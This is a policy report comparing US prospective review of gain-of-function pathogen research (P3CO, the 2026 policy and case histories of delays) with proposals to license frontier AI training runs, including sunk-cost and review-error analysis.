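# Review delays, sunk costs and pressure to approve expensive frontier training runs

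## Reviewing dangerous research before it starts

Prospective review is an outside judgement of a project's risks and benefits, made before the project may start or continue. Governments use it mostly where a single failure could do irreversible harm. In the US, companies need an agency's permission before they can sell a new drug, put a new type of airliner into service or run a nuclear reactor. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on licensing AI models, uses these regimes as templates for "approval regulation" of AI, in which a company must demonstrate safety and then wait for permission.

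Inspection and liability both let people start dangerous research without prior approval. Inspectors check work that is already under way. The inspector general of the US health department, for example, can investigate laboratories that hold listed pathogens and fine those that break the rules. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court orders whoever caused it to pay. The prospect of paying may make people more careful, but only up to the amount they could pay, and no laboratory or company could compensate the world for a pandemic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses a passage in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he wants regulation in addition to liability, "not either alone".

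### Pathogen research and the P3CO framework

Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, alters an organism's genes to give it a new ability or enhance an existing one. The policy debate concerns a small part of that field, research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The debate began in 2011 with two government-funded projects on whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals through the air. At the time, H5N1 killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), supporters of such experiments argue that knowing which mutations are dangerous helps with surveillance and vaccines. Critics respond that safer methods could yield much of the same knowledge, and that an accident or theft could start the kind of pandemic the research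 is meant to prevent. In October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for selected experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS while officials worked out how to assess them.

A case-by-case review, named P3CO after "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", replaced the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted it in December 2017. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (ePPPs), which it defined as pathogens that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, were likely to cause serious illness or death, and resulted from work that increased their transmissibility or virulence. The definition excluded pathogens found in nature and those resulting from surveillance or vaccine production.

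A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If the funding agency then judged that the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an ePPP, it had to refer the proposal to a department-level group with members from fields such as biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health. The group applied eight criteria. Among other things, the potential benefits to society had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to be able to do the work safely, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question equally well. The group recommended against any proposal that failed even one criterion. It could also recommend funding on condition that the scientists changed certain experiments or added safety measures. The funding agency then made the decision. The group reviewed four projects in total while the framework was active, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*,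 the official record kept by the department's preparedness office.

The framework contained no deadline. Its successor, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, has a soft one. A new independent board should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for work that answers a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The policy has no rule for what happens when time runs out without a decision, such as treating silence as approval, refusal or an extension, so an applicant whose review passes day 90 keeps waiting.

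### The stages of a frontier training run

A frontier training run is the training of an AI model at or beyond the capability of the best existing models. Only a few companies can develop a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

The company first builds or rents a cluster, a very large number of specialised chips wired together to work on one job. Its researchers then train much smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data and to predict how a large model will turn out. The full training run starts with pretraining, usually its longest stage, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

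Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but few useful habits. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected material and reward it for good outputs, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. The company can then use the model internally, perhaps to help build the next one, before releasing it to customers or the public. In practice the stages overlap, and developers often return to an earlier one.

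An outside reviewer could step in at several of these points, and so can a company. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved the start of one model's pretraining from November to January and has separately introduced a 14-day wait before any new model helps to improve later ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the proposal closest to P3CO. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence on the capabilities they expect, their security and their plans for testing. In time a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for certain high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches.

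Belfield acknowledges the difficulty that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A reviewer who decides before pretraining is therefore judging a forecast. The P3CO reviewers also had to judge what was "reasonably anticipated", but they could at least ask what a known virus with a planned change was likely to do. AI regulators have resorted to using the amount of computation as a proxy for danger, with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), although mainly about restricting large pretraining runs, concedes that pretraining computation is "a highly imperfect proxy for risk", since danger can also arise from other activities, including the use of existing models. The proxy has probably become less reliable, because recent gains in capability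 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A reviewer who looked only at the pretraining plan would miss both.

### Sunk costs, errors and the price of waiting

Sunk cost is money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. Remaining cost is what it will still take to finish the project, and it falls as work proceeds. A company should not start a $500 million training run if the finished model will be worth $400 million. But if it discovers the model's true value only after spending $300 million, it should continue, because another $200 million will get it a model worth $400 million. The $300 million already spent is irrelevant to that decision. A manager who says "we have spent too much to stop" reaches the right answer by a bad argument, because the same argument would justify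 finishing a worthless model.

Only part of what a company spends on a training run is a sunk cost. If the company owns its data centre, it can train a different model there next month. It cannot recover the electricity and weeks of chip time already used on a half-finished run, except for whatever it can salvage from the partly trained model.

Reviewers can make two errors. A wrongful approval lets through a project that should be stopped, and a wrongful refusal stops one that should go ahead. Let *p* be the probability that a project is of the dangerous kind, *H* the net harm if a dangerous project goes ahead, and *B* the net benefit of a harmless one. Approving then carries an expected loss of *pH*, and refusing an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Approval is the better choice when

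*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be a hundred times the benefit, the reviewer should refuse any project with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

Nobody knows the risks and benefits of dangerous research well. The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt a risk-benefit assessment can settle whether gain-of-function research should proceed, because data on laboratory accidents are scarce and people differ in the risks they will tolerate. Others reply that many fields make such assessments on incomplete data. A reviewer can wait for better evidence, but waiting delays the research.

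Delay has a downside whatever the verdict. If a project with benefit *B* has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and the harm would be a hundred times the benefit, approving it immediately carries an expected loss of 0.005 × 100*B*, or half of *B*. A perfect review would remove that loss, so society would gain even if the delay used up nearly half the project's benefit. Real reviews catch less, so they justify shorter delays. If the applicant would keep the whole benefit but suffer only a hundredth of the harm, a perfect review would spare it an expected loss of only 0.005*B*. A delay that used up 2% of the benefit would then leave the applicant worse off even though society as a whole gained, so even a careful and honest applicant could object to it.

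Delay costs the applicant money from the first day, in salaries and idle equipment, and may also lose it a lead over rivals. The applicant can put a figure on these losses. Any harm from a wrongful approval comes later and falls largely on people who had no part in the decision. In pathogen research, institutions and their funders bear the burden of extra oversight, while an accident could harm people anywhere. Wrongful refusal can also harm distant people, such as patients who never get a vaccine that the forbidden work would have made possible, but the applicant argues their side.

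Belfield expects the burden on AI companies to be light. A frontier run already involves long planning and internal risk assessment, so sharing that assessment with a government would add little work, and a computation threshold would exempt smaller runs. That is plausible for the paperwork, but it leaves out the time companies would spend waiting for an answer. The wait could matter much more because, by Belfield's account, the most capable models take months to train and occupy a large fraction of a company's computing power.

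### Public grants and private permission

Pathogen reviews are an imperfect guide to what would happen with training runs, partly because P3CO reviewers advised on grants. When they turned down a project, the department didn't fund it, but the scientists could still look for money elsewhere, subject to other rules such as those on listed pathogens. This left a sizable gap, since a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, by one estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites. The 2026 policy goes somewhat further. It requires any institution that takes federal money for life sciences to check all its life-science research against the new definitions, whoever pays for it. The policy strongly encourages other institutions to do the same but doesn't require it. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in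 the US would require further legislation.

Frontier training runs are privately financed, so a government could not delay one by withholding a grant. It would need the power to forbid the run, which is much more to ask of a legislature. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that a licensing regime with this power would survive in the US courts. Belfield suggests that governments could instead reserve access to advanced chips for companies that accept oversight.

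A scientist applying for a grant usually doesn't have the money yet, but a privately funded AI company may have bought or rented its chips long before review begins. If so, companies could push harder for quick approval than the record of pathogen research reviews suggests.

The other reason is timing. Most of what governments called AI model review in 2026 was pre-release review, in which a government or outside body tests a finished model before the public gets it. A US executive order of that year, quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, and expressly creates no licensing requirement. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe,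 but these stronger powers would also apply at deployment.

A major advantage of reviewing a model just before release is that reviewers can test the model itself instead of relying on a forecast. By then, however, the cost of pretraining is sunk and the remaining cost is small. Some of the danger is also already present, since the company may be using the model internally and thieves can steal it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation, so far only in outline form, that would act earlier in places by embedding evaluators inside companies and setting speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI.

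## How long US reviews of pathogen research took

The P3CO framework gave reviewers no deadline, and the official record of their cases mostly gives years rather than dates. Estimating how long the reviews took means combining that record with two government audits and one applicant's account of a failed proposal. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that applicants lost less time to the review itself than to arguing over whether a project needed review, preparing the paperwork and waiting for the government to rewrite its rules.

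### From application to decision

P3CO review was an addition to the ordinary grant process. All four projects that went through it came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Independent experts first judged whether a proposal was good science. If NIAID was considering funding it, a programme officer checked whether it might involve an ePPP, and an institute committee then decided whether it needed to go to the department. NIAID advised its staff to err on the side of inclusion, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

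An applicant whose proposal NIAID had flagged could seek department-level review, modify or remove the experiments in question, or submit a new proposal, according to a later audit, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). The official record covers only projects that went to the department, so it leaves out projects that applicants redesigned or shelved to avoid review.

Those who continued needed a risk-benefit analysis and a risk mitigation plan. HHS said the plan could include redesigning experiments, tightening laboratory safety, checking whether existing drugs and vaccines would work against the new pathogen, and deciding in advance how to publish the results responsibly.

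NIAID then referred the project to the department's review group. The group's chair chose its members, and a senior health official confirmed them. Officials told GAO that the group assessed each proposal against every criterion. To judge whether a laboratory could do the work safely, for example, it looked at the institution's record of following safety rules.

The group's recommendation did not bind NIAID, because the National Security Council had concluded that only the agency awarding a grant could decide whether to fund it and on what conditions. NIAID made the final decision, wrote any safety measures into the grant's terms and reported back to the department and the White House science office. An applicant could therefore face delays at NIAID, their university or the department, so a deadline for the review group would have covered only part of the wait.

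### The four projects

ASPR lists these referrals and outcomes:

| Project | Referred | Review group's view | NIAID's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019, with conditions |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019, with conditions |
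| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | ePPP parts not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts |
| Unnamed project, mainly ePPP work | 2024 | ePPP parts not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

The first two projects had passed scientific peer review in 2013 and already had awards when the White House announced its funding pause in October 2014. NIAID released the money about six years after peer review, but the pause took up more than three of those years. NIAID referred both projects for P3CO review in 2018 and released the funds in 2019, so that review took at most two years and may have taken much less.

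During the pause, NIAID let the scientists spend their funding on other research under the same awards. When the review group considered the original experiments, it found no safer method that would answer the question equally well. It recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIAID made them conditions of the awards. NIH's support for the mammal project ended in August 2020, so the scientists had at most 20 months of funding for work they had waited six years to do. The group accepted ePPP work in only two projects, the two that already had awards, which may not be a coincidence.

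ASPR and GAO give different accounts of the 2019 project. According to ASPR's record, the review group found the ePPP parts unacceptable as proposed. GAO reported in its 2023 audit that the group had found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the scientists switched to methods that did not involve an ePPP. In both accounts, NIH funded the project without the ePPP work. If GAO's account is right, NIH was more cautious than the reviewers, which the framework allowed because their advice was not binding.

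ASPR gives almost no information about the 2024 project. Another version of its record, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, adds that the project "consisted mainly of ePPP work". HHS does not publish proposals that it declines to fund.

### The SARS-CoV-2 proposal

Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* includes one applicant's account of a P3CO review. In 2021, the applicant's team found a stretch of the SARS-CoV-2 genome where new mutations kept appearing. The mutations probably helped the virus thrive in people, and the team thought understanding them could help with surveillance, vaccines and treatments.

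With approval from a university biosafety committee, the team built a slightly weakened version of the original Wuhan virus and then a second version that also carried the mutations. The second version replicated better than the first in laboratory dishes and caused more disease in animals. The scientist who spoke to Undark said neither replicated as well as the original Wuhan strain.

In February 2022, the team applied to NIH for money to study why the mutations had this effect. An expert panel found the proposal worth funding but said that it had to go through P3CO review first. The team objected that a weakened Wuhan virus could not compete with the strains of Covid-19 then circulating, but NIH overruled the objection. The team had made the altered virus before it applied, so the review could only affect whether NIH would pay for more work with it.

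The reviewers asked for many biosafety documents but offered no template. "We had to craft what we thought they wanted," the scientist said. The paperwork took hundreds of hours, and the team corresponded with officials for more than a year before it submitted its materials in January 2024. After more exchanges, the team learned in July that the review group had rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

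All of this comes from one scientist, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of a public backlash. An HHS spokesperson did not address the scientist's specific complaints. The account fits the official record: the only project referred after 2019, probably the one the scientist described, went to the department in 2024 and received no funding.

Undark also showed a description of the proposal and the timeline to Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had helped the government decide in 2012 whether to publish the controversial bird flu papers. Imperiale said he would need more information to judge whether the work was dangerous enough to need special review, but he had no doubt that the process had been too slow. He suggested that even a three-month wait for an answer was unacceptable.

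The whole process took about 29 months. Roughly 23 months passed before the team submitted its materials, and the other six were spent on the review of the complete file and the exchanges that followed. The official record shows only a referral in 2024 and omits the earlier wait. Some of the 23 months went to peer review, which every applicant has to go through, but over half went to the scientist's "more than a year" of exchanges with officials.

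A long review can lead to a refusal even when nobody has learned anything new about a project's risks. In the previous section's example, the harm was a hundred times the benefit, so a reviewer could approve a project only if its chance of being dangerous was below about 1%. A project with a 0.7% chance would pass. If a long wait halved the benefit but not the harm, the limit would drop to about 0.5% and the same project would fail.

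That may have happened here, but if the team was right that its virus could not compete with newer strains, the risk had probably been falling along with the usefulness of the results. The reviewers could reasonably judge the proposal by what it could still achieve in 2024, but the government had caused at least part of the delay that it then counted against the applicant. A refusal on those grounds is also weak evidence of whether the research would have been acceptable in 2022.

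### Why it took so long

The argument over whether the SARS-CoV-2 proposal needed review was predictable, because HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated", the phrase on which every referral depended. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". The framework referred readers to a 2016 report for examples, but GAO found that those examples merely repeated the definition. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had found it necessary to write its own guidance on applying them.

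Unclear criteria can lead funders to refer harmless projects for review or to miss dangerous ones. GAO worried mainly about missed projects, because the review group could consider only what funders sent it. NIAID's advice to err on the side of inclusion reduced that risk, but it probably also led to more disputes with scientists who thought their work was harmless.

Applicants also had little idea of what would satisfy the reviewers. HHS published the eight criteria but not how the group applied them. NIH, by contrast, publishes its scoring guidance for ordinary grant applications and explains how it selects reviewers. HHS kept the names and qualifications of the P3CO reviewers secret, so GAO could not establish whether the group had the necessary expertise. Officials wanted secrecy because some staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research, and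 because it would protect applicants' intellectual property and allow frank discussion. HHS could still have published a template or an anonymised example of a good risk-benefit analysis, either of which could have saved the SARS-CoV-2 team some of the hundreds of hours it spent.

A backlog is unlikely to have been the main cause of delay, at least at the department, where the review group received four projects in about seven years and none between 2019 and 2024. NIAID and NIH staff had much more to screen. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 pathogens and toxins covered by a separate policy on research that could be misused. A backlog could have formed at that stage, although neither audit reports one. The department may also have been slow because it had so few cases. A group that sees a new project every couple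 of years has little chance to develop a routine, and its applicants have few earlier decisions to learn from.

The rules were also changing for much of this time. In January 2020, HHS asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory panel, to evaluate the P3CO framework. The pandemic interrupted that work, and the board began again in February 2022, the month the SARS-CoV-2 team applied. Its January 2023 draft report made 13 recommendations, including more transparency in review and approval, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). NIH posted the final version that March, according to its *Statement on the Final Report* (2023).

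GAO published its first audit in the same month as the board's draft. It asked HHS to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about who reviewed proposals and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and said it expected the advisory board's work to inform its next steps. According to GAO, HHS had not carried out either recommendation by December 2025, almost three years later. The team behind the SARS-CoV-2 proposal prepared its papers under a framework that two official bodies had told HHS to improve, though there is no evidence that officials held up the proposal to wait for new rules.

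Neither audit was designed to measure how long reviews took. GAO judged the framework against five elements of effective oversight, none of which was speed: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. The 2026 audit recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. That would be useful, but HHS could do all of this without disclosing how long reviews took.

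### The 2026 policy

In May 2024, the White House issued a replacement for the P3CO framework with a much wider scope. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. On 5 May, a new president signed an executive order that required officials to revise or replace it. In June, NIH suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. That policy came in July 2026.

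P3CO reviewers asked whether the benefits of a dangerous experiment justified its risks. The U.S. government now prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" altogether, and a new board reviews borderline projects to make sure they don't fall into that category. A risk mitigation plan must show how the scientists will avoid doing prohibited work, rather than how they will do it safely. Benefits still count to some extent, because a footnote tells reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and other medical products against its possible harm to society.

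The board, called the independent third-party review body, will serve all federal funding agencies. To protect the board's independence, ASPR plans to run it through a federally funded research and development centre, an outside organisation that does research for the government under contract. Government officials can still be members, and the funding agencies still make the final decision. Unlike the P3CO group, the board must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It must also publish an annual report on its recommendations. These requirements address much of GAO's criticism, though the threats that HHS described may deter people from serving if their names are made public.

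The policy does less to settle arguments over who needs a review. It defines research as having "the potential" for a harmful outcome if relevant experts would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. However, applicants must also distinguish work with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, which is prohibited, from work that "could potentially" have one, which needs review. The U.S. government calls the policy "a single, clear standard". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists disagree, including supporters of tighter regulation who fear that the vague wording will make the rules more complicated.

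The new board will probably be much busier than the old group. P3CO covered only ePPPs. The new definitions cover seven kinds of outcome, such as making an organism resistant to treatment or able to infect new species, and they apply to agents that harm animals or crops as well as people. Fewer projects will qualify because the work must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, but the board could still receive far more than the old group's four projects in seven years. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work falls outside the definitions. A queue could then cause real delays for the first time.

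The policy sets a 90-day target, but the 90 days begin only when the board receives the review materials, after much of the work is done. Before applying for a grant, a scientist who thinks a project may meet the definitions must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis with a committee at their institution. If an agency is interested in funding the project, they must then write a full assessment and a mitigation plan. If the same rule had applied to the SARS-CoV-2 proposal, the 90 days would have started in January 2024. Meeting the target would have shortened a 29-month process by about three months, and the applicant would still have waited for a length of time that Imperiale thought unacceptable.

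The earlier steps could also save time, because a team that had to discuss the definitions with its own institution before applying might discover the problem at the start instead of after an expert panel had approved the science. It could then prepare the full assessment while the panel was still working. The funding agency can still flag a project that the scientist and the institution considered harmless, which is how the 2022 dispute began. The policy also does not specify whether the 90 days stop running when the board asks for more information, only that applicants should reply "in a timely manner".

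The 30-day route avoids some of this delay for emergencies and national security, but the applicant cannot request it. Only the head of a research agency, or a representative, can do so, after consulting the president's science and national security advisers. The potential benefits of the research must exceed its potential risks, so the agency that wants the work done has to judge much of the same question as the board before the board sees the case.

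The time limits on scientists are firmer than the board's 90-day limit, which carries no stated penalty. Anyone who finds that a funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grant and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

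No one yet knows how long a review under the new policy will take. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the board, and ASPR promises on its reviews page to give further details "at a later date". Funding stays suspended until the board exists and agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by 16 January 2027. If agencies take until then, scientists whose projects NIH suspended in June 2025 will have waited about 19 months before the 90-day clock can start.

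## How researchers responded to slow review

Scientists who faced a P3CO review of unknown length had alternatives to waiting. Some dropped or redesigned the project. Others argued that the definition did not cover their work, or used funding that did not trigger federal review. Scientists also complained in public, and some had opposed special reviews for years before P3CO existed.

### Complaint and lobbying

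In July 2014, about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss laboratory safety. They called for a risk-benefit assessment of gain-of-function experiments, and hundreds of scientists signed their statement. A group called Scientists for Science issued a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards, which also gathered hundreds of signatures. According to Undark, the virologist Vincent Racaniello announced it on a podcast by saying "we don't agree with the fact that we need a risk-benefit". The P3CO framework came three years later, so slow reviews under it cannot explain this opposition.

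Later complaints were more often about the process. By 2023, virologists and biosafety experts largely agreed that federal vetting was too opaque and too slow, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. Virologists also argued against stricter rules. That year, dozens warned in the *Journal of Virology* that restrictive laws could leave the United States less able to respond to new viruses. The American Society for Microbiology opposed the Risky Research Review Act, a bill that would let a board appointed by the president block federally funded research that might make certain pathogens more dangerous.

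Critics of the research lobbied too. Biosafety Now, a group founded in 2023, pressed Congress for strict regulation and promoted a state bill in Wisconsin. The Senate bill's sponsor had consulted the group's co-founder Bryce Nickels, who told Undark that the bill would amount to a ban on gain-of-function research. A virologist who believed that would have reason to oppose the new board even if it worked quickly.

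### Shelved and redesigned projects

Shelving experiments is the response most clearly linked to delay. The New York Times interviewed nearly two dozen virologists, some of whom said they had stopped proposing sensitive experiments because research plans were languishing in government reviews. Anice Lowen, an influenza virologist at Emory University, said scientists were backing away "just in anticipation of the delays and paperwork". According to the article, this reluctance partly explains why the P3CO group had seen only three projects by then.

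Secrecy made the delays harder to bear, since a laboratory can plan around a six-month wait if it knows to expect one. One applicant told the newspaper that he did not know how long the evaluation would take, who was doing it or what safety measures might satisfy the reviewers.

The best-documented redesign is by Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University. In 2018, Sutton proposed experiments on whether H7N9 bird flu could evolve to spread easily between mammals. NIH's scientific panel recommended the project for funding. According to Sutton, the P3CO group then asked about training, equipment and worker screening, and in February 2020 it reported that the work could go ahead with a few clarifications. He supplied them that summer. By then Covid-19 had arrived, and his main contact at NIH told him the agency would not fund the animal experiments because there was "a lot of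 controversy about this kind of work".

In September 2021, NIH funded a different version, which used a weakened virus and no live animals. Sutton called it less risky but less informative. Emily Erbelding, an NIH official, gave another explanation for the refusal. She said the proposal had needed additional reviews, and the updated version had arrived near the end of the financial year, when officials had little time to decide.

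The newspaper describes Sutton's project as the third the P3CO group reviewed. His account therefore supports GAO's version of the disputed 2019 case, that the reviewers were satisfied and NIH was more cautious. It also means the review did not force the redesign, at least not directly. But if the group had finished a year earlier, NIH would have decided before the pandemic.

Sutton has since stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments. He blames the long, unpredictable review process, which made it hard to keep his laboratory running. His testimony carries some weight because he did not oppose oversight. He said he had worked to put his project through a second government review that it could technically have avoided.

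It is harder to say whether the redesign was a loss. P3CO reviewers were supposed to check for safer methods, so a scientist who switches to one may be doing what officials hoped for. Some scientists doubted that Sutton's original experiments would have revealed enough to justify the risk, since viruses behave differently in ferrets and in people. Others thought only animal studies could answer the question. A scientist could also keep a risky experiment but describe it differently, which would defeat the purpose of the review. Neither of GAO's audits reports such a case, but one would be hard to detect.

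Some redesigns had nothing to do with slow review. In 2021, the US Agency for International Development announced a $125 million programme to collect unknown animal viruses around the world. Its scientists proposed no gain-of-function experiments and no work in China, and the agency approved their biosafety plan. After two senior Republican senators demanded a halt, the scientists cut the number of countries and agreed to inactivate viruses in the field. The agency cancelled the programme anyway in 2023, before fieldwork had begun. Some government officials had also doubted its value or feared that it would help makers of biological weapons, so a quicker review would not have saved it.

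### Definitions and exemptions

Applicants could avoid department-level review by persuading the funder that their project fell outside the definition. The team behind the SARS-CoV-2 proposal tried this and failed, but the wording left plenty of room for argument. *Gain-of-function research* (Schmidt, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nicholas Evans as saying that "no one agrees on what it is".

NIAID told Schmidt that the 2014 funding pause had applied to all influenza viruses but only to the two specific coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of the research, replied that officials had meant to cover whole groups of related viruses, and that the policy's text never made NIAID's distinction. The virologist Susan Weiss said the rule's wording and its intent might differ, and that she did not know which should apply.

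Slow review made such arguments more worthwhile. Suppose disputing the definition delays a project by one month and has a one-in-four chance of success. If review takes 24 months, a dispute saves six months on average. If review takes three months, a dispute saves about three weeks on average, which is less than the month it adds. Faster review would probably lead to fewer disputes even if the definition stayed vague.

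Officials have continued to rely on scientists to classify their own work. After the executive order of May 2025, NIH told everyone it funded to identify any current research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A scientist who reported such work could expect to lose the funding, at least temporarily.

An exemption lets work continue even though it is covered by the pause, unlike a ruling that the work falls outside the definition. During the 2014 pause, the head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. According to GAO, NIH identified 21 projects or awards with experiments subject to the pause, while Schmidt counts 18 affected laboratories. These figures can both be right because a laboratory can have several awards. GAO does not report how many of the 21 received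 exemptions, so its total does not show how easy exemptions were to get. A high number of exemptions would not prove that scientists were evading the rules either, because some of the influenza projects put on hold turned out to be low-risk, and releasing those corrected a mistake.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

EcoHealth Alliance is a New York non-profit that studies how diseases pass from animals to people. In 2014 it received an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses, and it passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) describes how a condition in this grant took the place of an outside review.

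On 28 May 2016, after reading a progress report, NIAID told EcoHealth that its work might be subject to the funding pause and asked for more information. EcoHealth replied on 8 June that the hybrid viruses it planned to make were highly unlikely to be dangerous. It also offered to stop the experiments, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next if any of the viruses grew faster than a set limit. On 7 July, 40 days after first raising the issue, NIAID ruled that the work was not subject to the pause and adopted the limit as a condition.

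NIAID reconsidered the grant after the P3CO framework replaced the pause, and in July 2018 it told EcoHealth that the experiments fell outside the new rules too. NIH officials told GAO that nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. The officials had little data on how dangerous the hybrids might be and chose growth as a warning sign. The conditions for the grant's fifth year required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if a virus grew more than ten times as much as the natural strains. Further work might then need department-level review.

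EcoHealth's report on that year was due in September 2019. NIH should have followed up within 30 days but did not request the report until July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted it that August. NIH concluded that a virus had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the experiment showed enhanced growth and said it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. NIH could not establish whether the two reports described the same experiment. The inspector general agreed with NIH that a progress report was not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should notify it.

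The inspector general took no position on whether the grant should have gone to the department. NIH says neither experiment was connected with the virus that causes Covid-19.

A limit of this kind has an advantage over prospective review because nobody has to predict the result of an experiment. But it can detect a dangerous virus only after someone has made it, and it works only if the scientists report promptly and the funder reads their reports. In this case, nearly two years passed before NIH had the report it needed to judge whether further review was necessary.

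There is little sign that EcoHealth proposed the limit to escape a slow review. P3CO did not yet exist in 2016, and a project that fell under the pause would have lost its funding indefinitely, which was a stronger reason to argue over the definition than any review delay. The decision may also have divided officials. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports, based on internal emails, that an informal NIH committee cleared the work despite misgivings, although the publisher is a campaign group, not a neutral source.

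NIAID used a similar condition again in 2020. Its staff noticed a possible ePPP issue in another EcoHealth application on 30 April, asked for details the next day and decided on 7 May that no further action was needed, without sending the question to NIAID's own review committee. They then added a term that required EcoHealth to stop work and notify NIAID if certain results occurred. The decision took a week, while the SARS-CoV-2 team, whose proposal NIH classified differently, waited 29 months for its answer.

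### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University released a paper on a hybrid of two Covid-19 strains, which they had made to find out why the Omicron variant caused milder illness. Gillum and Vogel (2022), specialists in laboratory safety and science policy, report that the hybrid killed 80% of the mice in one experiment. The university replied that it was less dangerous than the original virus.

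Much of the official dispute was about funding. The paper acknowledged NIH grants, but the university said it had paid for the experiments itself. NIH told GBH News that NIAID had neither reviewed nor funded them (*Boston University defends COVID-19 research, calling criticism inaccurate*, 2022). Erbelding nevertheless said that NIAID should have known about the work beforehand (The Hill, *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*). The laboratory's director disagreed, because the agency's money had not supported that part of the research, but admitted that "it is a murky world" (Offord, *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*).

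In a letter of 20 October, NIH (2022) gave the university five days to explain why the paper cited five NIH grants. Waters (2022), the university's head of research, answered that the scientists should not have cited three of them, because the work did not arise from those grants or fall within their scope. The other two had paid for equipment, and Waters thought the paper was right to acknowledge them. The university promised to correct the paper, according to The Brink's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories*.

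Experts also disagreed over whether the experiments would have needed review if NIH had funded them. Syra Madad, a member of the federal biosecurity advisory board, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the experiments seemed to meet the P3CO criteria and called the episode "an epic communication failure". Some scientists replied that reviewers would probably have approved the work anyway. Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration had made similar hybrids that year, and the agency told CBS News that its internal committees had judged that research to be outside P3CO.

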